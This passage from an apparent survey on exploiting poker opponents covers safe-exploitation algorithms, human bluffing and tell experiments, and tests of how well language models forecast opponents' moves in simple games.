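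Even with a million recorded hands, raising p too far made the response do worse against Orange itself while it kept improving against the model. With fewer than 100,000 hands, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. A million hands of Orange playing itself were useless because Orange's style kept it out of many situations, and for those the model defaulted to predicting a call.

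Their alternative, the data-biased response, gives each information set its own p, which depends on how many times n the program has seen the opponent act there. If n is 0, so is p, and the program prepares for the worst in that situation. One of the formulas they tested is

p = n/(n + s)

multiplied by an overall limit on confidence. The constant s sets how much evidence the program wants.

Johanson and Bowling prove that, without the overall limit, this formula gives the strategy with the best worst-case result over all priors worth up to s imaginary observations in each situation. In the one-bet game, the worst such prior for a player who wants to stop bluffing consists entirely of folds. If s is 10 and her opponent has called 14 of 20 bets, she adds ten imaginary folds and gets a calling rate of 14/30, or 47%, so she stays with the equilibrium. After he has called 21 of 30 bets, the rate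 is 21/40, or 53%, and she stops bluffing.

The data-biased response worked with any amount of data and with the self-play hands. With only 100 or 1,000 hands, it gained very little but became only slightly more exploitable, as long as the limit on confidence was below 1. The version that trusted the model after a single observation failed. Its results against Orange got worse as confidence rose, as the restricted response's had. Every recorded hand showed both players' cards, so the same number of hands would provide less information about a stranger whose folded cards stay hidden.

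### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Both methods can put money at risk from the first hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies repeated games in which the amount a player may risk depends on what has happened so far. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the aim as exploiting an opponent while still expecting to win at least the value of the game, which is the average payoff that equilibrium play guarantees.

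The player starts with an allowance of zero. Whenever the opponent's mistakes raise her expected winnings above the value of the game, she adds the difference to the allowance. She may then use any strategy whose worst-case loss is within the allowance. The calculation has to use expected winnings because a lucky card isn't a mistake by the opponent and doesn't indicate what he will give away later.

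Suppose the first player in Kuhn's three-card game bets every hand. Betting with the 2 is a mistake that costs her 1/18 of a unit per hand on average against the second player's equilibrium strategy. After 20 hands, once he has established that she does this, he has an allowance of 20/18 units. He wants to call every bet when he holds the 2, because so many of her bets are bluffs. At worst, this costs him 1/9 of a unit per hand, so the allowance covers ten hands. If she keeps betting every hand, her losses triple from 1/9 to 1/3 of a unit per hand, and his allowance grows.

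In the one-bet game, however, the allowance stays at zero. Her equilibrium average doesn't depend on how often he calls, so his mistake gives her nothing to risk. She would have to stop bluffing to profit from it, and the rule doesn't allow that. This is a serious limitation for a bluffer, who can't try to exploit an opponent's calling mistakes until another kind of mistake raises the allowance.

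In large games, programs have only approximate equilibria, so they can't guarantee the exact value of the game. Jeary and Turrini replace that value with the worst-case payoff of the strategy the program already has. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar standard, adaptation safety, which requires only that exploiting an opponent not make the program more exploitable than it would otherwise be.

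### Checking the worst case before playing

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set a fixed limit on the expected loss per hand and check every new strategy against this limit. Their program, CS-RNR, starts with an equilibrium strategy and reevaluates it at set points in the match.

1. It groups similar situations and compares how often the opponent takes each action with the equilibrium frequency. It acts only on differences too large to be chance, allowing for the number of comparisons and for repeated checking.
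2. It builds a cautious model, using the smallest deviation that is consistent with the data.
3. It computes restricted responses to that model, trying higher values of p a step at a time.
4. For each candidate, it works out how much a perfect opponent would win. If the loss is over the limit, the program discards the candidate.

Step 4 doesn't use the opponent model, so an error in the model can reduce the program's profit but can't raise its worst-case loss above the limit. In Leduc hold'em, the six-card game, Li and Huang ran 800-hand matches against 24 flawed opponents with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. The table gives the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match.

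| Method | Gain per hand (chips) | Largest worst-case loss per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Best response, with the opponent's strategy known | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Full best response once test plays have proved profitable | 0.034 | Not computed |

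The coin toss earned slightly more than CS-RNR, but a perfect opponent could have won over 13 times as much from it as from CS-RNR. The fixed restricted response did nearly as well as CS-RNR and stayed within the limit, but the method doesn't enforce that limit, and in a smaller comparison p = 0.7 exceeded it. The check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, while computing each candidate takes almost seven seconds.

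CS-RNR gained less than a fifth of what was available. Much of the shortfall comes from the time it takes to confirm an opponent's mistake. Twelve of the opponents made small errors everywhere instead of one or two blunders. It takes about 1,000 observations to confirm that such a player takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. CS-RNR moved away from equilibrium against one of these twelve opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000.

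### Drift and traps

A good model can become wrong when the opponent changes his strategy. He may do this deliberately, folding early in the match so that he can call later. In the one-bet game this costs him nothing. Suppose he folds to every bet for 20 hands while the bettor plays the equilibrium strategy. She bets about 15 times, and if she started from a Beta(2, 2) prior, her estimate of his fold rate rises to 89%.

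She then starts bluffing with every worthless hand, and he starts calling every bet. Her average drops to $50. He calls 15 times before her estimate is back to 50%, so the trap costs her about $375 compared with equilibrium play.

Discounting old observations would help here too. If she multiplied the weight of past bets by 0.9 each time he responded to a new one, she would return to equilibrium after six calls and lose about $150. She would also react faster to an opponent whose habits were simply drifting. But because older bets would count for so little, her margin of error on a fold rate near one half would never fall below about 22 percentage points.

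A limit on worst-case loss protects her even if she doesn't notice the change. If she may risk $5 a hand, she can bluff with 60% of her worthless hands instead of all of them. The same trap then costs her about $94, but against an opponent who really did fold every time, she would make only $5 a hand more than with equilibrium play. Under the allowance rule she would lose nothing, because his early folds gave her nothing to risk.

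Li and Huang tested CS-RNR against an opponent that made obvious mistakes until the program began to exploit them, then switched to the strategy that did the most damage. CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips a hand over the match, while the same program without a limit lost 1.25. Another opponent played the equilibrium for 400 hands and then started making large mistakes. CS-RNR was slow to detect the change and kept playing the equilibrium.

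The program in *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the opponent has changed by comparing his recent actions with his longer record, and it returns to a fixed reference strategy if the two differ too much. Each departure from that strategy also uses part of a budget that is set for the whole session and never refilled. Before each departure, the program estimates the immediate risk and the value of saving that part of the budget for a better opportunity.

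In Leduc, the program raised winnings against weak opponents by 0.072 units compared with the reference strategy, and lowered them by 0.013 against the opponent that hurt it most. It took 78% of the valuable opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future. The budget measures how much the probabilities of the program's actions change (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), not money. In the one-bet game, cutting the bluffing rate from a half to a quarter uses less than a fifth of the budget needed to cut it to zero, but has half the effect on expected winnings.

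### Bluffing to learn

A player may bluff partly to learn how her opponent responds, as with the trial bluff that recovers its cost through later decisions. In the one-bet game she doesn't need to take a risk to learn this, because the equilibrium bettor already bets three quarters of her hands and sees whether he calls. In larger games, equilibrium play may seldom reach the decision she wants to study.

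Tests can also go on too long. The last method in the table from Li and Huang tested possible exploits on a tenth of hands and waited for its winnings to confirm that they worked. Against three opponents they never did, and the method lost overall because of what it lost on the tests. In a negotiation, a failed test can also damage a person's reputation.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) limits the worst-case loss from the tests themselves. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand and folds half the time. He might fold every weak hand, or he might fold half of his weak hands and half of his strong ones. Counting folds can't distinguish these strategies, because both produce the same betting. But if he calls, a second bluff will work much better against the second strategy, which sometimes calls with weak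 hands.

She can solve this by choosing a test after which every hand he doesn't fold goes to showdown. She then sees which hands he continued with and can subtract them from the hands he was expected to be dealt to find the ones he folded. Hoehn made a similar correction in Kuhn poker, and Guo extended it to hands with several decisions.

The number of hands needed to test the model depends on how often a strategy within the loss limit can reach the decision. If it gets there once in 50 hands and the opponent continues half the time, the player sees one useful showdown per 100 hands, so 200 showdowns take 20,000 hands. Allowing a larger loss can speed this up, but each additional dollar of risk helps no more than the one before, and often less. In simulations of a million hands against an opponent who folded too often on the last round, these tests raised the gain the program could guarantee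 by about 43% compared with watching the betting alone. The calculation assumes that the opponent never changes, which is implausible for a person over that many hands.

### What the guarantees cover

These guarantees apply to average results, so a player can follow any of these methods correctly and still lose to bad luck. The guarantees also differ in what they protect against.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
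|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nash response | No strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model | Whether the model is right, and how large the exploitability will be for a given p |
| Data-biased response | The best worst-case result over a set of priors | An opponent who changes after the program has collected its data |
| Safe exploitation | At least the value of the game over the whole match, against any opponent | Profits from mistakes that cost nothing against equilibrium play |
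| CS-RNR | Expected loss per hand within the limit, against any opponent | The total, because the loss can recur on every hand |
| Guo's tests | Expected loss per hand within the limit, against any opponent | The accuracy of what the program learns if the opponent changes |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | A limit on total departure from the reference strategy | How much money that departure could lose |

A small limit on losses per hand can allow a large loss over a whole match. With a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, an opponent who always found the best reply could win an average of up to 120 chips from CS-RNR over 800 hands. Safe exploitation would prevent this by limiting losses over the whole match, but the program couldn't exploit a mistake as soon as it found one.

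To guarantee a limit on its losses, a program also has to calculate the worst case. CS-RNR does this exactly in games with at most a few hundred information sets. For Texas hold'em, Johanson and his co-authors calculated the worst case in a simplified game, and a perfect opponent in the full game could win more than they calculated. These guarantees also don't extend to games in which both sides can lose. For such games, Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a method with separate settings for the player's confidence in a prediction and the risk she will accept.

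### When to leave equilibrium play

Equilibrium play is easiest to justify against good opponents and in short matches. It needs no data, opponents cannot trick the player into adopting an exploitable strategy, and the player gives up little if there is little to exploit. Li and Huang also tested their method on 12 Liar's Dice programs trained for different lengths of time. A perfect response could win 0.48 chips a hand from the least trained but only 0.03 from the best, and CS-RNR gained an average of 0.0065.

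Equilibrium play is cautious, and against weak opponents it can give up substantial winnings. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, point out that programs which approximate an equilibrium tend to win only slightly against such players. Johanson and Bowling report that in two successive years, the winner of a computer poker event scored on total winnings lost to some of its rivals but won overall by taking more from the weakest entrants.

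The worst case may also be unlikely. Davis (2015) argues that exploitability doesn't measure how likely anyone is to find the perfect counter-strategy, and that it can be a poor predictor of results against actual opponents. A stranger in a 200-hand match would struggle to work out a player's whole strategy, let alone the best reply to it. The risk is greater for a program that plays the same way for years against people who can study records of its play.

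The calculation from the one-bet game applies roughly to the hold'em programs. Against A60, the restricted response won 49 bb/100 more than equilibrium play and risked about 10, so it was worth using if the model had more than about a 17% chance of being right. Against S2298, the extra profit was only 1.4 bb/100 for the same risk, so the response was worth using only if that chance was above about 88%.

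## How do people bluff and judge whether they will be called?

In simple poker games, researchers can compare people's bluffing and calling rates with those in equilibrium. In *Randomization and Adaptive Learning in a Simplified Poker Game* (1997), Rapoport, Erev and colleagues had 30 pairs of people play three such games. The players with hidden information bluffed less often than in equilibrium, and their opponents called more often.

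The bettors may have been responding sensibly to people who called too much. The callers had no such excuse, because their opponents seldom bluffed.

*Blind Stealing* (Van Essen and Wooders, 2013) found a different pattern. It compared 42 students with no poker experience with 34 who played online and had an average of more than four years of poker experience. The game uses a deck of one ace and three kings. The first player puts one chip into the pot, the second puts in two, and each gets a card. The first player then folds or bets three chips. If she bets, the second player folds or adds two chips for a showdown. An ace wins the pot of eight chips, and two kings split it. Each pair played up to 200 hands and swapped positions after every hand.

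Betting with a king is a bluff, though it resembles a semi-bluff because another king can only tie with it. When she has a king, her opponent has the ace a third of the time and always calls with it. If he calls with a king at rate c, the bluff is worth

⅓(−3) + ⅔[3(1 − c) + c] = 1 − 4c/3

chips more than folding. This is zero when c is three quarters, his equilibrium calling rate. In equilibrium she bluffs with half of her kings.

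| | Bluffs with a king, hands 1–100 | Bluffs with a king, hands 101–200 | Calls with a king, hands 1–100 | Calls with a king, hands 101–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Online players | 65.5% | 65.7% | 73.3% | 75.3% |
| Novices | 72.5% | 65.3% | 79.9% | 77.0% |

In the second half of the match, the novices' average bluffing rate was statistically indistinguishable from the online players'. The novices had improved with practice, but both groups still bluffed far too often.

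Players who made extra bluffs had little reason to stop. Over the whole match, the online players called with 74.3% of their kings, so a bluff against a typical one gained about a hundredth of a chip. The extra bluffs could have lost many chips only if opponents had changed how they called. When a player bluffs with 65.6% of her kings, 57% of the bets that an opponent with a king faces are bluffs, and calling earns him 0.27 chips more than folding, so he should always call. But over the 100 hands he spends in that position, always calling would gain him only about four chips, while luck typically moves his total by more than 20. Each chip raised a player's chance of winning a $50 prize by half a percentage point, so four chips were worth about a dollar.

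In *Bluffing and betting behavior in a simplified poker game* (2009), Seale and Phelan had 120 people play against a computer that used either the equilibrium strategy or fictitious play, which adjusts to take advantage of poor play. Many errors in bluffing frequency don't lose players extra money against an equilibrium opponent, so comparing the two is a better test of whether people correct errors that cost them money.

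Individuals in Van Essen and Wooders's experiment also differed widely from their group's average. As a group, the online players called at almost exactly the equilibrium rate of 75%, but in the first half 13 of the 34 had calling rates too far from 75% to be explained by chance. Chance alone would produce fewer than two such players. Three novices bet every king they got as first player, and four called every bet when they held a king. A bluff would never have made one of those four fold a king, although the average for novices suggests it would work about one time in five.

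Inexperienced people called too often in both experiments, so a bluffer should expect a novice to fold less often than equilibrium theory predicts. The experiments found different rates of bluffing, perhaps because the games differed. Rapoport and his co-authors gave hidden information to only one player and described their game mostly in abstract terms, while Van Essen and Wooders used the language of real poker. In Van Essen and Wooders's game, a bluffer also often got half the pot back when an opponent called, which may have made bluffing seem less risky.

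### Experience and expertise

The online players whom Van Essen and Wooders call experts were students, not professionals. Most of the evidence on professionals that their paper reviews comes from other games. Palacios-Huerta and Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional soccer players, who have to be unpredictable when they take penalties, followed equilibrium strategies in laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley tried to repeat this in 2010 with American soccer professionals and professional poker players, and found no sign that skill at mixing actions carried over to the laboratory. Wooders reexamined the Spanish data and found that the players' results matched the expected frequencies too closely to look like independent random choices.

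The professional poker players in this work played an abstract game, so we can't infer from the results how often they bluff in poker. Van Essen and Wooders suspected that experts use their knowledge only in a familiar setting. Their results only partly support this, because the online players started closer to equilibrium than the novices but were no closer by the end.

Some of the online players supplied records of their real games, and those who bet often online also bet often in the experiment. A program could therefore use a player's record in one poker game as a prior for another, much as it might use his responses to all bet sizes as a prior for his response to one size. It should give the old record limited weight, because a habit that works at a full online table may be a mistake in a game with four cards.

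### First impressions and beliefs about the opponent

A person who has never seen an opponent play may judge them by appearance. Schlicht and colleagues tested this in *Human Wagering Behavior Depends on Opponents' Faces* (2010). According to Brain Blogger's *The Psychology of Poker* (2010), people assume that someone with a trustworthy face bluffs less, which can lead them to fold when they should call.

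Suppose a caller faces a pot-sized bet. He should call if the chance of a bluff is above one third. He would normally put that chance at 36%, but his opponent's trustworthy face lowers his guess to 30%, so he folds. If this guess has the weight of ten observations, a single bluff shown at the end of the hand raises it to 36%, and he calls the next pot-sized bet. Faces should therefore matter most in the first few hands. The experiment measured how people wager when they see different faces, so it doesn't show whether people with trustworthy faces bluff less.

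People also appear to think differently about human and computer opponents. *A Distinct Role of the Temporal-parietal Junction in Predicting Socially Guided Decisions* (Carter, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) used scans of people's brain activity during a simplified poker game to predict their next decision. The temporal-parietal junction, a region that is often active when people think about what others believe, provided information about the coming decision that other regions did not, but only when the opponent was a person who mattered for the player's future choices. *A Neural Mechanism of Strategic Social Choice under Sanction-Induced Norm Compliance*, a later paper on a different game, notes that adding this region's activity made predictions worse when the opponent was a computer.

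This is evidence that players process something extra when they face a person, but it doesn't show what they believe about their opponent or whether they are right. A brain signal could predict a bluff perfectly even if the player had badly misjudged the chance of a call. *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition* describes a version closer to ordinary poker, in which two people play face to face while researchers record activity in both brains.

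How people play may depend more on whether their opponent adapts than on whether it is human. In *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, Ogawa and Kameda (2019) had participants play an economic game against a person, a program that learned, and a program with a fixed game-theoretic strategy. Participants played similarly against the person and the learning program, but very differently against the fixed program. If poker is similar, how often a person folds against other people may not reliably predict how often he will fold against an equilibrium program.

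Some people also manage what the opponent believes about them. In *Neural signatures of strategic types in a two-person bargaining game*, Bhatt, Lohrenz and colleagues (2010) divided players into three types by how much strategic deception they used. The most deceptive players imitated a more honest type. In *The Functional Architecture of the Brain Underlies Strategic Deception in Impression Management*, 76 people played a version of the game. In each of 60 rounds, the buyer learned what an object was worth to her, from 1 to 10, and suggested a price. The seller then set the actual price. If it was below the object's value, the trade went through and the buyer kept the difference. Neither player got feedback.

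A buyer who always suggests a price of 2 gives the seller no reason to believe her. She could instead suggest 8 when the object is worth 2, and 2 when it is worth 9. In the first case, the seller will probably ask too much and the trade will fail, but she could have made at most one point anyway. In the second, she makes seven points if the seller accepts her price. The seller sees a mix of high and low suggestions, as he would from an honest buyer.

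The types also differed in brain activity during the game, but this doesn't show that the activity caused the deception. A false suggestion can make the buyer miss a profitable trade, but she can't lose a stake as a poker player does when an opponent calls a bluff.

### Tells

A tell is a movement or habit that reveals something about a player's cards. A poker teacher lists many in Playboy's *The Art of the Tell* (2002). He claims that bluffers become rigid and may hold their breath, while trembling hands usually mean strong cards. He also suggests reaching for one's chips while an opponent is tapping his fingers, then calling if the tapping stops. He says this has earned him hundreds of thousands of dollars, but we can't tell from his earnings how often the signal was right.

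Tells may be unreliable. In laboratory experiments, people who judge whether a stranger is lying usually do only slightly better than guessing. Poker players also fake their tells, and the same writer says most of them act weak when they are strong. But a tell doesn't have to be very accurate to be worth money. Suppose a player bets $100 into a $100 pot, and a third of such bets are bluffs. Without a tell, his opponent earns nothing on average by calling, the same as by folding. Now suppose the player goes still on 60% of his bluffs and 40% of his strong bets. When he is still, the chance of a bluff is 43%, and a call earns $29 on average. When he moves normally, the chance is 25%, and the opponent should fold. Using the tell earns the opponent an average of about $13 per bet.

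Finding such a tell takes a lot of evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 40%, she would need about 220 bets for which she knows his cards. If she sees his cards only when someone calls, and opponents call half the time, she would need to watch about 440 bets. A much stronger tell, such as stillness on 80% of bluffs and 20% of strong bets, would take only a few dozen bets to detect.

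For its coverage of the 2026 World Series of Poker Main Event, the American sports network ESPN introduced a computer system that reads players' tells. Luke Geel, an AI engineer with the US Air Force, had built it as a personal project. Pereira's *AI vs Your Poker Face* (2026) reports that the system tracks eye movements, blinking, posture, chip handling and fidgeting, and compares them with the outcomes of hands. It then estimates whether a player has a strong hand, is waiting for a card or is bluffing. Pokerati's *More Eyes on the WSOP* (2026) reports that the production company, Omaha Productions, planned to analyse only players who had been eliminated, so that nobody still in the tournament could benefit.

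The professionals' main objection was the lack of data. *Ny AI avslöjar om du bluffar*, in Dagens PS, reports that more than 9,000 people entered the tournament, but only a minority played at the three filmed tables, and only for a limited time. Michael Gagliano, who reached the final table, watched every second of the footage and doubted that he had found much he could use. Cameras that show the players' hidden cards would let the system learn from hands that ended in a fold, but they wouldn't increase the number of bets from each player. Testing many signals is also a problem, because if a system tested 20 useless ones for each player at the usual 5% significance level, on average one would appear reliable by chance.

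Players may not all have the same tells, which would make data pooled from many players less useful. In an interview quoted by Dagens PS, Gagliano said that a player may look confident because he overestimates a weak hand, or nervous because the stakes are high, whatever his cards are. Shaun Deeb, another professional, pointed out that cameras miss signals from the legs, voice, breathing and pulse. He said he would bet on his own team of human observers against the system.

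Professionals who sell or rely on this skill have an interest in believing that a machine can't replace it, and nobody appears to have tested Deeb's team against the system. Geel himself said his blind tests on other tournaments gave mixed results. ESPN didn't use the system in its coverage of the final table, and the production company gave no reason. So far there is no good evidence that the system can identify a bluff more accurately than an experienced player, or even than predictions based on the betting alone.

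### What moves people off the calculation

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If a player feels losses twice as strongly, her opponent must fold two thirds of the time, instead of half, for a $100 bluff into a $100 pot to seem worthwhile. This assumes she doesn't think of any of the pot as hers. If she still thinks of $50 of it as hers, giving up also feels like a loss, and her opponent needs to fold only 57% of the time. Two equally loss-averse players can therefore make different decisions, depending on what each counts as already lost.

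Being behind can change the decision too. Suppose she has lost $400 this evening and measures every result against the money she brought. She will still be losing whether or not the bluff works, so both results feel twice as large and the break-even fold probability returns to 50%. She will then make bluffs she would have refused at the start of the evening. An opponent might think she had lost her temper, although her preferences have not changed.

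Poker players use the word "tilt" for bad play caused by anger or frustration, often after an unlucky loss. An angry player might call everything to win his money back, or fold more often because he is afraid of losing more. To find out which, a bluffer would have to keep a separate record of how he responds to bets after big losses. She would need nearly 50 such bets to detect a drop in his fold rate from 50% to 30%, which is more than she is likely to see in an evening.

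Some people also dislike being caught. If showing a failed bluff feels as bad as losing another $20, the pot-sized bluff needs folds 55% of the time. The caller may want to avoid being fooled. If he would pay $20 for the satisfaction of seeing the bettor's hand, he should call when the chance of a bluff is above 27%, instead of 33%. Together these motives would produce too few bluffs and too many calls, as Rapoport and his co-authors saw.

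Risk aversion doesn't explain why Van Essen and Wooders's players bluffed too much. Their experiment turned chips into chances of winning a single prize, so ordinary caution about money gave players no reason to depart from equilibrium. Loss aversion doesn't easily explain it either. Some players bet aggressively both online and in the laboratory, which suggests that lasting individual habits matter more. But the researchers compared betting records, not personality tests, so their results don't identify a trait that could predict how a stranger will play.

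### People compared with programs

Novices needed only about 100 hands of Van Essen and Wooders's game to reach the online players' average rates. Programs learn a general strategy from many more hands. Fortune (2019) reports that Pluribus, the six-player poker program, learned by playing millions of hands against itself. Hoehn's program needed about 50 hands of Kuhn poker for the different task of learning about one opponent. The human experiments don't provide a comparable figure, because they record what people did and not how likely they thought a fold was. Professionals may learn faster than novices, but they also have years of experience with similar players, so counting only the hands in the current match would be misleading.

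People can use faces, voices and posture, while most poker programs use only the cards and the betting. These cues help people only if they are accurate. A novice may fold to a bluff because the bluffer looks honest, a mistake that a program that can't see the face won't make. Online players also lack most of these cues, so any advantage professionals have in reading people should be greatest at a real table.

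Programs are better at randomizing than people, who tend to fall into patterns. If a strategy requires bluffing with half of its kings, a program can draw a random number each time. Van Essen and Wooders found that the choices of four novices and two online players fitted a simple rule of always betting a king if they had folded the previous one. Anyone who noticed could have called their next bet with confidence. Noam Brown, who helped create Pluribus, said in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that the program is meant to be unpredictable. A person can get much of the same benefit by basing the decision on something random, such as the suit of a card.

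The online players were more consistent than the novices, but they made the same mistake in both halves, bluffing with about 65% of their kings. A program with a fixed strategy also repeats its mistakes, but it doesn't get tired or angry, which matters over a long match. Gagliano, who played against Pluribus in 2019, said afterwards that exploiting opponents' fatigue is a large part of poker among people, while Pluribus simply collected money whenever he made a mistake.

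The matches between professionals and Libratus or Pluribus are the most direct comparison, but they measure total winnings, and a program can win more money without being better at predicting when a particular person will fold. To compare that ability, researchers would have to give professionals and programs the same history of play, ask them for a fold probability before each bet, and check the forecasts against what the opponent did. They could then repeat the test with video of the opponent to measure how much seeing the opponent helps the professionals.

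## Can language models work out what an opponent will do?

Researchers built most of the programs described so far for one game or a few similar ones. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a large amount of text and can play an unfamiliar game after reading the rules. It starts with general knowledge about poker and people, but without a count of how often a particular opponent folds or a list of strategies he might be using. To predict how he will respond to a bluff, it has to use whatever record of his play it receives.

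Working out what an opponent will do, and acting on it, takes three abilities: prediction, inference and use. For example, an opponent might believe that 23% of bets are bluffs and fold 65% of the time. Prediction means forecasting the 65% fold rate, which a player could do by counting his folds. Inference means working out his 23% estimate, which lets the player foresee that he will start calling once he has seen a few bluffs. Use means choosing the right action based on either number, which for a pot-sized bet is to bluff.

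A player's winnings don't show which of these abilities she has. For example, she would make a pot-sized bluff whether she forecast a 51% or a 95% chance that her opponent would fold. She can also do well without a forecast by playing the equilibrium strategy.

### Winning without a forecast

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested the three abilities separately, using repeated hide-and-seek. The seeker gained a point for guessing which of two places the hider had chosen and lost a point for guessing wrong, and the hider's score was the reverse. The opponents were programs, including k-ToM learners of different depths, so the researchers could look up each one's exact beliefs and its probability of choosing each place, which is impossible with a person.

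A player who chooses at random is right half the time and averages zero points. Against a 2-ToM opponent, a small version of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lost 4.9 points per 50-round match as seeker and 11.1 as hider. The largest version lost 13.0 and 16.1, and made the right choice in only 37% of rounds as seeker and 34% as hider.

The same large model won 49 of 50 rounds in each of 20 matches against a simpler program, which stays where it is after a win and moves after a loss. This score doesn't show that the model had worked out the rule, because a player who alternated between the two places regardless of what the opponent did would also win every round after the first.

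Training can also improve play without producing good forecasts. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 9,600 examples of the best action in recorded matches. Its average result against the 2-ToM opponent rose to roughly break-even, from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. A second version, also trained to name the opponent's strategy and next action, improved too. The researchers compared this second version's confidence in each of the opponent's possible actions with the true probabilities in six recorded matches. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 36 percentage points. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of 23 percentage points.

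One remedy is to make the model write down a prediction before it acts. Against the 2-ToM opponent, this raised the hider score of GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released in 2026, by 9.0 points per match. Its 1.7-point gain as seeker could be chance. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized version, did worse when it wrote predictions, scoring about 27 points lower as seeker and 32 lower as hider against the program that stays after a win and moves after a loss. Those Qwen runs also differed in other ways, so the written prediction may not explain the whole drop.

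A written prediction helps only if the model acts on it. A seeker should choose the place where she expects the opponent to be, but the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen named that place as its best action in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. A hider should choose the opposite place, and Qwen named that one in 959 of 1,000 decisions. It seems to have favoured the opposite place in both roles. GPT-5.4 did not make this mistake in a smaller test of 54 decisions.

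Consistent answers don't guarantee good forecasts or good play either. After a different kind of training, which rewarded accurate forecasts and actions that followed from them, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were consistent with each other more than 99% of the time. Its forecasts were still worse than always predicting 50%, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

### Supplying the opponent's belief

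Xie and colleagues measured forecasting on its own by giving GPT-5.4 records of ten-round matches and asking, after each round, for the probability of the opponent's next action. The records were fixed, so the model's answers couldn't change what the opponent did next.

In one test, the researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the exact rules the opponent used to update its beliefs. The model could do the mathematics of the opponent's reasoning. It applied the rules round by round, working from its own earlier results, and 52 of its 54 forecasts were within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct value.

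The model did much worse when it had only the record and didn't know what kind of opponent it faced. Over 216 forecasts from 24 matches, its typical error was 25 percentage points. Asking it to estimate the opponent's belief first reduced the error to 24 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The belief estimates were off by 16 points, while a constant answer of 50% would have been off by 11.

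The researchers then replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of the opponent's belief with the true one, on 54 decisions from six matches.

| | With its own belief estimate | With the true belief |
|---|---|---|
| Typical forecast error | 21 points | 12 points |
| Decisions that matched the best action | 36 of 54 | 52 of 54 |

The researchers also gave the model beliefs taken from other matches, because any extra number might have prompted it to reason more carefully. GPT-5.4's choices were worth about 0.3 points more per round with the true beliefs than with the borrowed ones, so the improvement came from having the right information.

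Hide-and-seek is easy once the hider knows what the seeker believes. If he expects her on the left, he will probably look there, so she should hide on the right. Poker takes a little more reasoning, because a bluffer who knows that the caller puts the chance of a bluff at 23% must also know that the caller needs 33% to call a pot-sized bet. The result shows that GPT-5.4 can use a known belief to choose an action when this takes little reasoning, but it comes from only six matches, and real opponents don't report their beliefs.

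GPT-5.4 may also have had too little evidence to infer those beliefs. It had at most nine rounds to base each forecast on, while a program that counts folds may need hundreds of observations. However, a predictor that the researchers had trained on other matches reduced the typical error to 14 points using the same records, so the records contained useful information that GPT-5.4 failed to use. The trained predictor did have a big advantage, because it had already learned how these opponents tend to behave.

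In a six-match pilot, letting GPT-5.4 keep its earlier answers as notes improved its forecasts in some conditions but not in others. The pilot had only one match for each combination of role and opponent, too few to detect a modest benefit.

### Training a model to forecast

Training directly on forecasts worked much better than training on actions, as long as the model received a description of its opponent. Xie and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen on the true probability of the opponent's next action. Each example gave the opponent's type, settings and starting beliefs, but not its current beliefs or the rules for updating them.

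| Forecast training | Specification supplied in the test | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 28 points |
| Always with the specification | Yes | 10 to 11 points |
| Always with the specification | No | 23 points |
| Further training, always with the specification | No | 22 points |
| Further training, half of it without the specification | No | 18 points |

These errors are large enough to affect the decision to bluff. Suppose an opponent folds 60% of the time and a player's forecasts follow a bell curve centered on that figure. With a typical error of 11 points, the player would put the fold probability below 50%, and wrongly give up a pot-sized bluff, about 18% of the time. This would rise to about 29% with a typical error of 18 points, and about 33% with 23 points.

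Training without the specification therefore recovered part of what the model lost. Its forecasts improved for 1-ToM and 2-ToM opponents but got worse for 0-ToM, the simplest of the three. Even for 2-ToM, the researchers couldn't be confident that the model's forecasts were better than always predicting 50%. They also haven't shown that better forecasts on fixed records lead to better results in live matches.

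The model did worse when it was asked to track more of the opponent's thinking. One version had to write out the opponent's entire internal state, up to 37 numbers, before giving its forecast. Its typical error was 27 points, even after the researchers excluded its invalid answers. The result shows that a model can learn to forecast an action well without being able to reconstruct the beliefs behind it. It doesn't prove that modelling beliefs is a bad approach, because this version also had to produce much longer answers and its training differed in other ways.

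### Playing against a known strategy

Betting games test more directly how much a model gains from information about its opponent. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used 50 computer-generated two-player betting games, related to Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em but with extra features such as auctions and chances to peek at a card. Twelve language models played more than 40,000 matches. Because the games were new, the models couldn't have memorized their solutions.

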